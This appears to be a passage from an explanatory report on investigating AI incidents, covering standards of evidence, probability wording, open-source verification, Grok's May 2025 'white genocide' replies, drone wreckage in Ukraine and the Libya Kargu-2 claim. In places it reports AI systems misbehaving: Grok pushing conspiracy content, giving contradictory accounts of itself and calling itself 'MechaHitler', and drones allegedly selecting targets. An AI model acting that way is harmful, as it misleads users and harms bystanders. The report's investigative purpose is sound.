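The usual reply to this objection is adverse inference, which means concluding that missing evidence would probably have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it. The strength of this inference depends on how much more likely the party would be to withhold the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose developers refuse to release logs in 90% of cases where the claim is true and 30% where it is false. A refusal then triples the odds that the claim is true, raising its probability from 64% to 84%. But if their lawyers refuse 90% of requests regardless of what the logs show, a refusal doesn't change the probability.

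Many refusals have other plausible explanations, such as user privacy, trade secrets or military secrecy. The Pentagon might have kept its Minab findings private whether or not Maven recommended the school, because the strike was embarrassing either way. Adverse inference also cannot supply details that only the missing record contained, such as which version of a model was running.

The law also limits what can be inferred from missing evidence. According to Just Security, a US legal forum, the International Court of Justice does not have to accept an applicant's claims when the other side produces no evidence, and the applicant's own evidence must still meet the standard of proof. In US federal civil cases, a judge must find that a party intended to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. A company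 that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, will usually avoid that instruction.

Courts can accept indirect evidence while keeping the standard of proof high. The International Court of Justice did this in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned a minefield in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. Because Albania controlled the area, the court allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

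Another approach is to impose a duty to preserve evidence and treat any breach as a separate wrong. In January 2020, the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, reports that the court found Myanmar had violated the order. With this approach, investigators do not have to guess what the lost evidence contained, but the duty does not cover evidence that disappeared before it was imposed. For AI incidents, this is a reason to require companies to keep logs before anything goes wrong.

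Investigators who can't obtain the missing records may choose a lower standard of proof. OHCHR accepts that a commission's choice of standard may depend on the information it can get. A lower standard is defensible if the finding's consequences are correspondingly mild, but a regulator shouldn't impose the same fine on weaker proof just because proof was hard to get.

### Putting uncertainty into words

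Many reports grade their findings with words such as "confirmed", "highly probable" and "possible". These are useful only if the writer and the reader understand them in the same way. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
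| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale omits "possible" and "confirmed." Almost anything is possible, so the word is of little use to a reader. Taken literally, "confirmed" means more than 99% certain, but people often use it to mean that an official has repeated the claim. Definitions have also changed over time. *Write Right* (2005), an internal column on report writing at the US National Security Agency, acknowledged past attempts to attach numbers to such words. The reader whose question prompted the column recalled that "possible" meant about 20% and "probable" about 80%.

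ODNI also separates probability, which is how likely a claim is to be true, from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. After thousands of tosses, someone can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

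Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* shows how writers can report confidence in their evidence without saying how likely their conclusion is. A US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iran would be technically unable to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The analysts evidently trusted their evidence, but a reader cannot tell whether they thought the chance of being wrong was 1% or 20%.

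The system has not worked smoothly. The National Intelligence University found that agencies use confidence levels inconsistently because the standards never defined them. In The Cipher Brief, a writer who has worked on thousands of assessments called the probability scale restrictive and cumbersome, and estimated that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it. The writer also said analysts were "quite unlikely" to use the scale, meaning less than 30% of the time, which is not one of the scale's ranges.

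Research suggests that readers' interpretations of "likely" match ODNI's range better on average than individually. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles earlier experiments. In one, people gave "likely" an average probability of 72%, comfortably within ODNI's range. But in another, the middle half of responses ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter of people put it below 55% and a quarter above 85%.

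The evidence is mixed on whether people interpret "possible" consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions that found broad agreement on most words, but not on "possible". It also cites work that includes "possible" among five expressions consistent enough for a standard scale.

Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people take the same expression of uncertainty to mean a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when the consequences are severe. Readers may therefore think "likely" means a higher probability in a report on a fatal AI incident than in one on a fake court citation.

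Printing a percentage range beside a term like "very likely" makes the term less ambiguous. For example, a report could state that a chatbot very likely (80–95%) invented a citation. A separate sentence could explain that the investigators' confidence is moderate because they had the user's transcript but not the provider's logs.

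## What can be established from public sources alone?

People outside a company or an army rarely see its logs or files, but they can still investigate an incident using public material such as posts, videos, satellite images and company statements. Practitioners call this open-source investigation, which is unrelated to open-source software.

The standard guide is OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its authors had war crimes and human rights violations in mind, but most of the method also works for a misbehaving chatbot. It has six phases, which investigators often repeat as new information raises new questions:

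1. Online inquiry: investigators search for material and monitor known sources. They write down their research question, their assumptions and the search terms that led them to relevant material.
2. Preliminary assessment: before saving an item, they ask whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable, whether it is safe to download and whether it is likely to disappear.
3. Collection: they capture the item in a form as close to the original as possible.
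4. Preservation: they store it so that they can find it again and show that nobody has altered it.
5. Verification: they assess the reliability of the source and the content.
6. Analysis: they interpret the material, draw conclusions and identify what is still missing.

If an item is likely to disappear, investigators should immediately save the best version they can find and verify it later. Platforms are especially likely to remove graphic or offensive posts, which may also be the best evidence of a violation.

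A screenshot is enough for an investigator's own notes. For evidence that may go to court, OHCHR sets a minimum of the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Ideally, investigators also save embedded images and videos, upload times, relevant comments, the name of the person who collected the item, and a hash. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was genuine to begin with. A copy in an independent web archive helps to show that it was, because the investigator could not have forged that copy alone.

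### Checking the source, the content and the file

To check a source, an investigator looks for the earliest version of an item and asks whether the person who posted it could have witnessed the event. For a technical check, the investigator examines the file. A phone may store the time and coordinates in a photograph's metadata, for example, but many platforms remove this information and anyone can edit it. To check the content, the investigator compares what is visible or audible with things the uploader did not control.

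Geolocation is the most common content check. The investigator picks out fixed features in a picture, such as a water tower, a road junction and a row of hills, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images or other photographs. A water tower alone proves little because there are many like it. The match becomes convincing when several features line up from a single camera position and nothing visible contradicts it.

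Shadows can help establish what time of day a picture was taken. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a 3-metre pole with a 3-metre shadow means the sun was at 45 degrees. Once investigators know the place and the date, they can calculate when the sun was at that angle. There are usually two such times, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which is right.

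Shadows are less useful for finding the date. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a 3-metre pole's noon shadow is only about 5 centimetres longer on 6 July than at the June solstice, too small a difference to measure in most videos. The shadow is also the same length in early June. Weather records may identify the date if the video shows rain and only one of the possible days was wet. The upload time gives the latest possible date.

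### Grok's replies in May 2025

The incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa is a good test of these methods, because Grok posted its replies publicly on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives an example in which Grok did this after a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics. An investigator would need to save the question as well as the reply, because only the question shows that the user had not raised the subject.

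The next step is to establish when the behaviour began and ended. The ID number in an X post's web address encodes when the post was created, so investigators can date each reply without relying on the time shown in a screenshot. 404 Media reported that the behaviour lasted for a few hours on Wednesday 14 May. The following night, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about "3:15 AM PST" on the 14th, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

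The time xAI gave could mean either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC, because California was on daylight time in May. Public posts offer a way to check. If the first affected reply came between the two times, xAI probably meant local time and wrote the wrong abbreviation. If affected replies appeared well before 10:15, xAI's explanation would be incomplete.

According to an AFP report carried by Space Daily, Grok began deleting the replies after a backlash, so anyone collecting them had to work quickly. Copies saved independently by several people would still establish the behaviour, but an investigator who arrived a week later could no longer count the original replies.

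The cause is harder to establish from outside. Many unrelated users received similar replies, so a trick by one user is unlikely to be the cause. The sudden start and quick end also fit a changed prompt better than retraining, which usually takes longer to carry out and reverse. But a change to the material Grok retrieved before answering could have looked much the same. The main evidence for a changed prompt is xAI's own statement.

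Grok's explanations do not help much. According to AFP, it told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. But according to eWeek, it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. The first answer agrees with xAI's later statement, but an investigator with only the two answers would have had no good reason to prefer it.

Public sources reveal even less about who was responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised measures to stop employees from doing this, which suggests that an employee made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also had an interest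 in calling the change "unauthorized", because this shifts the blame from the company to an individual. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI gave a similar explanation for an earlier incident in February.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can now compare the dates of changes in the prompts' wording with the dates of changes in Grok's behaviour. They had reason to make this comparison in July 2025, when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed a directive (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). However, they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

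### Screenshots and shared chats

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so the first public evidence of a harmful answer is often a screenshot. A screenshot by itself proves very little. Anyone can open a chatbot's web page, edit the text in their browser and take a picture that looks identical to a real one. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a villain.

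A shared chat link is good evidence that the provider's system produced the words in it. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation as a page on the provider's own website, and a user cannot easily forge the text on that page. The user can delete the link, however, so an investigator should archive the page straight away.

The page may still be misleading about why the chatbot gave its answer. ChatGPT's shared links, for example, do not show the user's custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. A user could instruct the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, ask an innocent question and share only the result. To rule this out, an investigator could ask the user for a full export of their data and a screen recording of their settings. A trick by one user is also much less likely if unconnected people report the same unusual answer on the same day.

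### Drone wreckage in Ukraine

Physical evidence can similarly show what a system can do without showing why a particular event happened. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a UK-based organisation that traces weapons, explains its methods in a report with Hayes (2025), *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*. Its investigators photograph a recovered weapon where they find it, record the markings on its parts, and ask manufacturers and governments to identify the parts' buyers. They sent more than 1,500 of these requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

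This work can help establish when a weapon was built and where its parts came from. One Iranian-designed Shahed drone, recovered on 22 April 2023, contained a voltage converter made between 9 and 15 January that year, so the drone must have been built and used within about three months of the converter's manufacture. In another Shahed, the investigators found a Japanese part from the same production batch as parts in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer had sent the batch to a Hong Kong company in 2017.

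Conflict Armament Research (CAR) and Hayes also acknowledge that some parts are counterfeit, many have no serial number, and investigators see only a portion of what Ukraine recovers. They could not tell from the remains of two Russian missiles based on the Kh-55 whether the missiles had carried explosives or were decoys. CAR also withholds some identifying markings to protect its tracing work, so outsiders can't repeat every step. The 13 dispatches from Ukraine that CAR lists between May 2022 and February 2024 are mostly about who made a weapon, when, and from what parts, and none is about an AI module.

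A computer chip is also unlikely to settle how a drone chose its target. The Jetson, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI models, has turned up in several Russian weapons with different degrees of autonomy. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* says a Jetson module lets the Lancet-3 seek and track objects autonomously. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, judged that drones with machine vision, including the Lancet-3, still relied on people to distinguish targets.

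The V2U, another Russian drone, is a similar case. Ukraine's military intelligence called its ability to search for and select targets with AI its key feature, according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. But the drone also carried a router and a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), so a person might have been watching or steering a V2U over a mobile connection on any given flight.

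Video of a strike may not show whether AI chose the target or steered the drone. EDR Magazine's *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* notes that people assume a drone used AI when its footage shows a box around the target. The box suggests that software detected an object, but a pilot may have chosen the object and flown the drone into it.

The best-documented claim of a fully autonomous killing in Ukraine goes further than any of these. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian officials and experts concluded from the wreckage that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

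| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Ukrainian officials and experts | The drone could have followed preset coordinates or a pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin module | Officials; Nvidia, from photographs of two other drones | What the module was doing during the flight |
| Terrain images stored on the module | Officials | The images help a drone navigate but do not choose a target |
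| Code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | Officials | Whether the code selected a target before the crash |

The code is the most important item because no other item distinguishes a drone that picks its target from one that flies to a programmed point. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to check. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the remains of the fatal drone. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. This partly filled a gap, since TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had noted earlier that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in a recovered Molniya.

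The officials may well be right. Their account is detailed, and Meduza adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. But Ukraine has an interest in the finding. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) said that the country's intelligence agency had published details of the missile's module in August partly to help block supplies of such parts to Russia. An independent laboratory could test the claim about the July strike if Ukraine gave it a hashed copy of the module's storage. A timestamped record of the software locking on to a propane tank would be direct evidence that AI chose the target.

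Summaries of the evidence tend to lose these distinctions. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but in Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. Another entry, *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), says that the module's presence "strongly implies AI use", which treats a capability as evidence of use. The long dispute over drones in Libya in 2020 is also about the difference between having a capability and using it.

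### Fake media, signatures and detectors

All of this work assumes that most pictures and videos are real. As fakes become easier to make, even genuine videos become weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a convincing video appears if an event happened, and a 2% chance that someone fakes one if it didn't. A video then multiplies the odds that the event happened by 30, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 77%. If the chance of a fake rises to 30%, the same video only doubles the odds, and the probability reaches 18%.

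Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss a real recording as one of them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this effect the "liar's dividend." Fakes of real events also do damage. If the AI-generated picture of Minab circulated without its caption, people who learned it was fake could doubt that the strike happened at all.

C2PA, a standard backed by camera makers, software companies and news organisations, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. The record includes a hash of the content, which no longer matches if someone later alters that content. A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file, but not that the scene was real, because a camera can photograph a screen or a staged event.

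The C2PA standard has also had practical problems. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found that the multiple-exposure function could make the camera sign an image it had not taken. The following month, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real. Since platforms often remove or ignore the data, and most cameras never add it, investigators should not treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery.

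Detection software instead looks for traces of AI generation in the file. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower on a standard performance measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Newer detectors may be better, but the programs that make fakes have also improved.

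Even a good detector can mislead someone who ignores how common fakes are. Suppose it flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files. If one file in a hundred is fake, only about 8% of the flagged files will be fakes. A flag can give investigators a reason to examine a file more closely, but geolocation and an independent recording from another angle are usually better evidence. A forger can make one convincing video fairly easily, but making several that match each other, the weather and the satellite record is much harder.

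### What never becomes public

The biggest limit of open-source investigation is that some harms leave almost no public traces. OHCHR warns that online material under-represents people with less access to phones, the internet or education, and that some of them are "doubly invisible" because they face more than one kind of discrimination. For example, a woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not discuss sexual violence on it. The type of harm matters too, since a bystander can film an eviction more easily than abuse in a private home.

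Public reporting of AI incidents has the same bias toward visible cases. Grok's replies were public, strange and easy to share, so journalists noticed them within hours. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice in a private conversation, that person may never find out it was wrong. Someone whose benefits claim is rejected by software may not know that software was involved, and even if they did, they would have nothing to screenshot.

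Wreckage is also a biased sample. Some of the drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed intact, so investigators could examine their computers. Drones that worked as intended left less behind. If the drones that failed differed from those that worked, for example because they ran an earlier version of the software, the surviving computers would mislead investigators about the rest.

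Investigators can correct some of this bias by searching in more languages, consulting people from the affected community and looking beyond social media. OHCHR also advises them to question official statistics, because governments overlook some groups too. But better searching cannot show how many incidents nobody noticed or posted about. A hundred screenshots of a harmful answer can show that a chatbot gave it repeatedly, but to calculate how often, an investigator would also need to know how many people asked the same question and received a harmless reply.

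## How do UN sanctions panels reach findings, and did a drone attack people autonomously in Libya?

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on a country, it often sets up a panel of experts, a small group of independent specialists who investigate violations. A panel uses much of the same public material as a journalist, but it can also write to governments and companies with the Council's authority. It reports to a committee of Council members, which decides whether to act. The panel on Libya was set up in 2011 and monitors an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the panel found in its latest report that five states, including Italy and Türkiye, had breached the embargo, and it named three people as responsible for violations.

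The famous claim that a drone in Libya hunted down people in 2020 without a human in control rests on a few sentences in an earlier report by this panel. That report, the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), has 548 pages and is mostly about smuggled weapons, ships, aircraft and money. The war was between the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, backed by Turkey, and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, backed by the United Arab Emirates.

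A panel cannot search a building, seize a computer or force anyone to testify, so it depends heavily on what states choose to hand over. In the year before the report came out, the Libya panel sent 205 letters to states and received 116 replies. Turkey answered three of 11 letters and the Emirates nine of 18. Companies answered 62 of the 116 letters sent to them. Because the Council had called on states to cooperate, the panel could report a failure to respond as a breach in itself, and it found that Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates had repeatedly failed to cooperate.

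### The panel's rules of evidence

Panels take their basic standards from a 2006 report by a Security Council working group (S/2006/997). The Council never made these standards binding. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, it unanimously took note of them "with interest" and asked its committees to do the same.

The Libya panel drew particularly on paragraphs 21 to 23 of the working group's report. According to the panel, the standards call for verified, genuine documents, concrete evidence and, wherever possible, the experts' own on-site observations. If the experts cannot inspect something themselves, they look for several independent sources and give more weight to first-hand witnesses and the main participants.

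Publishing such rules may also help a panel get information. In *Compendium*, from a wider review of UN sanctions, members of expert groups said clear public methods would make states feel more secure in dealing with them and so more willing to share what they know.

The panel set out its own, more detailed rules in an annex:

- **Social media:** the panel does not use a post as evidence unless several independent or technical sources, which can include eyewitnesses, corroborate it.
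- **Attacks on civilians with explosive weapons:** the panel needs at least three types of source from a list of ten. These include two eyewitnesses or victims, an outside organisation that investigated independently, satellite images, and technical evidence such as photographs of fragments from two unrelated sources.
- **Official statements:** the panel accepts what officials announce through their official channels unless it establishes facts to the contrary.
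- **Opportunity to reply:** a named party should normally have the chance to give its account and supply evidence.
- **Agreement:** if the six members disagree, five of them, including the coordinator, must support the text. A recommendation to put someone on the sanctions list must be unanimous.

The annex is less clear about how sure the panel has to be. In its rules for human rights and war crimes cases, the panel first asks for "reasonable grounds to believe" that an incident happened as described. In the next sentence, it gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt". These are near opposite ends of the usual range of standards of proof. Elsewhere the panel claims the "highest achievable" standard, which is not a fixed threshold, because what is achievable falls when the panel cannot reach witnesses and documents.

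Part of the annex may be out of date. It describes the panel as unable to visit Libya, although the experts travelled there in late November 2020.

### How the rules work on a ship and an airline

The panel's strongest findings are about ships. It treated a ship as suspicious only when the ship showed several of 12 warning signs, such as frequent changes of name or owner, odd routes, and periods when its tracking transmitter was off. The panel then looked for direct evidence.

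The cargo ship Bana left the Turkish port of Mersin on 24 January 2020 with Gabès, in Tunisia, as its declared destination. On 27 January its transmitter stopped sending a signal. When the signal returned more than 62 hours later, the ship was heading away from Libya. The panel calculated that covering the distance should have taken about 30 hours, which left nearly 33 hours unexplained.

Besides the gap in the Bana's track, which does not prove that the ship delivered weapons, the panel obtained a receipt for fuel the ship took on in Tripoli on 29 January and crew photographs of a howitzer and anti-aircraft guns on board. Italian authorities had seized the ship in Genoa, and three crew members told them they had unloaded military equipment in Tripoli. The tracking data, receipt, photographs and testimony were consistent with one another, though any of them could have contradicted the rest.

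The panel also graded its shipping findings, so a reader can see that some are firmer than others. It counted five violations, one "highly probable" violation and two interceptions. It attributed one violation, and "possibly" three, to the Bana. The grading is not perfectly consistent, since a separate list of "confirmed" violations has six ships on it.

Giving the accused a chance to reply can prompt a panel to check its evidence further, as happened with Azee Air, a Kazakh cargo airline. The panel suspected the airline of flying military cargo from the Emirates to Haftar's forces, partly because its aircraft kept disappearing from public tracking sites. The airline's lawyer answered that pilots could not switch parts of the tracking system on or off, and that North Africa had too few ground stations to follow every flight. The panel put this to Kazakhstan's aviation authority and checked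 the response with an independent technical source. It concluded that crews could stop the tracking broadcast, and that satellites now covered areas without ground stations.

The airline also supplied documents for nine flights, which weakened its case. For a flight on 20 January 2020, one document named a charitable foundation in Egypt as the recipient of the cargo, while another named a unit of the Emirati armed forces.

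### What the panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target and explodes. Olivier Dujardin, an analyst at a French intelligence research centre, writes in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that the drone carries less than a kilogram of explosive, flies for about 30 minutes and can go up to 5 kilometres from its operator, who controls it from a tablet.

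Paragraph 63 of the panel's report covers the Tripoli government's offensive in spring 2020. The panel wrote that larger, remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" (weapons that wait in the air before striking) as examples of the autonomous weapons. It added that these "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator.

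This passage involves four claims that are often treated as one: that Kargu-2s were in Libya, that someone used them to attack Haftar's forces, that they attacked autonomously, and that they hurt or killed people.

The presence of the Kargu-2 in Libya is the best supported of the four claims. The panel's list of embargo violations has an entry for the transfer of the Kargu-2, dated 27 May 2020, with Turkey as the responsible state. The entry refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic about the drone. The panel explained that these infographics contain the details and evidence of major violations, and the violation in this case was the delivery. In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that the Tripoli side "probably" had another Turkish drone, the Anka, but it did not qualify the presence of the Kargu-2.

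Because the sentence uses "or", it would be literally true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack and no Kargu-2 had flown. But in the next paragraph, the panel wrote that retreating units faced continual harassment from remotely piloted drones "and" lethal autonomous weapons, so it probably did mean that both took part. However, it gave no date, place, unit or number of drones for any attack by a Kargu-2.

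**Autonomous mode.** A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one. The panel described what the drones could do, but did not make clear whether "programmed" refers to software STM installed at the factory or a setting an operator chose before an attack. "Remotely engaged" could mean that a person was controlling the drone or only that the attack came from far away.

Even if the drone had lost its link to the operator, that would not prove it had chosen its own target. According to Dujardin, the operator normally marks a target on the tablet and the drone then follows and attacks it by itself, which helps if an enemy jams the radio in the last few seconds. A drone used this way resembles a guided missile that needs no help after launch. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a drone that searches for a target after its operator releases it, but the panel did not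 describe a case of this happening.

The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties", but the preceding sentence is about Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems, and the phrase appears to refer to those systems.

### The evidence behind paragraph 63

The panel gave its sources for this part of the report in a single footnote, attached to the heading of a six-paragraph section on how the war had changed. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published articles on Turkey's role in the war, the panel's own analysis and "social media commentary". The panel did not link any of these to a particular sentence, so the information about the Kargu-2 might come from an officer who watched an attack, from a post that repeated STM's advertising, or from both.

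For comparison, the panel's annex on four ships that supplied the Tripoli side is 22 pages long. A reader can follow one ship, the Bana, from port to port and check much of the panel's reasoning.

The panel may well have had better evidence than it published, but most of its likely sources probably could not have known whether the drone was acting autonomously. Dujardin argues that witnesses on the ground would have needed equipment to detect the drone's radio signals and knowledge of which frequencies to listen to. He suspects that the panel extrapolated from the manufacturer's documents.

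Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher who did much to bring the passage to public attention, makes a similar point in an article from The Verge: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the article as part of a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

If a Kargu-2 looks the same to an eyewitness whether or not a person is guiding it, the eyewitness is equally likely to see it dive at a truck in either case. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a hundred such sightings would not change the odds that the drone was autonomous. A photograph of the wreckage has the same weakness unless someone can also read the drone's memory, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

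Testimony from the operator, a mission record on the tablet, or a recording of radio traffic in the area could distinguish between the two. If investigators could show that a drone hit something 8 kilometres from where its operator launched it, beyond the 5-kilometre range of its radio, it had probably lost contact, unless another transmitter relayed the signal. The panel published no evidence of this kind.

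| Claim | What the panel published in support | Does it meet the panel's own rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey supplied Kargu-2s to the Tripoli side | A dated entry naming Turkey, with an annex on the drone | Probably |
| A Kargu-2 attacked Haftar's forces | Two general sentences and a list of sources for the whole section | Impossible to tell from the report |
| It attacked autonomously | A description of what the drone could do, and the same list of sources | No |
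| It killed or injured someone | Nothing, because the panel did not claim this | Does not apply |

This test is slightly harsh, because the rule about three types of source covers attacks on civilians, and the targets here were fighters and military convoys. The general rules on independent sources and social media still apply. The panel could also reply that it never needed to know how the drone chose its targets. Turkey broke the embargo by delivering the weapon, whatever the software did afterwards, and paragraph 63 was meant to explain how foreign weapons had changed the war.

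This is a good explanation for why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't make the evidence any better. The public record neither establishes nor rules out that a drone attacked people autonomously in Libya. The Tripoli side probably had a drone that could do it, and enemy jamming would have been a reason to try.

### What Turkey and the manufacturer replied

The opportunity to reply seems to have mattered little in this case. STM does not appear among the companies the panel wrote to. The panel wrote to Turkey's defence procurement agency twice between October 2019 and early 2021, but the agency answered neither letter.

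Several Turkish companies, including the vehicle maker BMC and the security firm Sadat, did reply to the panel's letters. The panel did not publish the subject of each letter, so its two letters to the agency may not have been about the Kargu-2.

The denials came after publication. The EurAsian Times, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked targets autonomously. Güleryüz said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes. Shephard Media's headline, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, describes a broader denial than the article's opening sentence, which is about the drone's use in Libya rather than its capabilities.

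The difference matters because İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's procurement agency, conceded the capability. He said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field it "technologically", but that it never engaged a target it had not fully identified. He based this assurance on the Turkish armed forces' procedure for giving the final order. But the panel had described attacks by the Tripoli government's forces, and Demir did not explain who gave the order when Libyans operated the drone.

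Both men had an interest in denying the claim, so their statements are weak evidence about what happened. In the reported denials, neither man disputes that Kargu-2s were in Libya, which slightly strengthens the panel's finding that they were there. The denials also create a problem for the panel, because its own rule is to accept officials' public statements unless it has established facts to the contrary, and it published no such facts about the drone's mode.

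### How "or" became a killing

Most of the coverage began about two months after the report came out. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with reporting the passage first. The passage was already public, so neither needed a new source in Libya to report it.

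In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), Kallenborn said the drone was clearly used in the conflict, but it was unclear whether it had selected a target autonomously or harmed anyone while doing so. He thought the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that it did. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) reports him as saying that the drone could attack people autonomously, but that it was unknown whether anyone had used it that way.

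Others were less careful, sometimes within a single article:

- Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating that a drone able to select its own targets attacked soldiers, then adds "if confirmed" in the next sentence.
- iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021) acknowledges that any deaths are unclear, but states as fact that no human was operating the drone.
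- Military Africa describes a drone that hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers without instructions.
- The Verge's otherwise sceptical article applies the panel's phrase about "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces instead of the Pantsir systems.

Later accounts also dated the attack more precisely than the panel did. An NPR story that Connecticut Public (2021) and WRVO (2021) carried places it in a skirmish in March 2020, and Dujardin dates it to 27 March, the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive. The panel wrote only that the attacks came afterwards, and it dated the transfer of the Kargu-2 to 27 May. Haftar's forces did not leave the Tripoli area until early June, so the retreat could have happened weeks after the date that journalists gave.

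Several experts objected to the coverage. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that the panel had not explained how independently the drone acted or how much control people had over it. She added that loitering munitions were not new. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He said the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute any casualties to one weapon.

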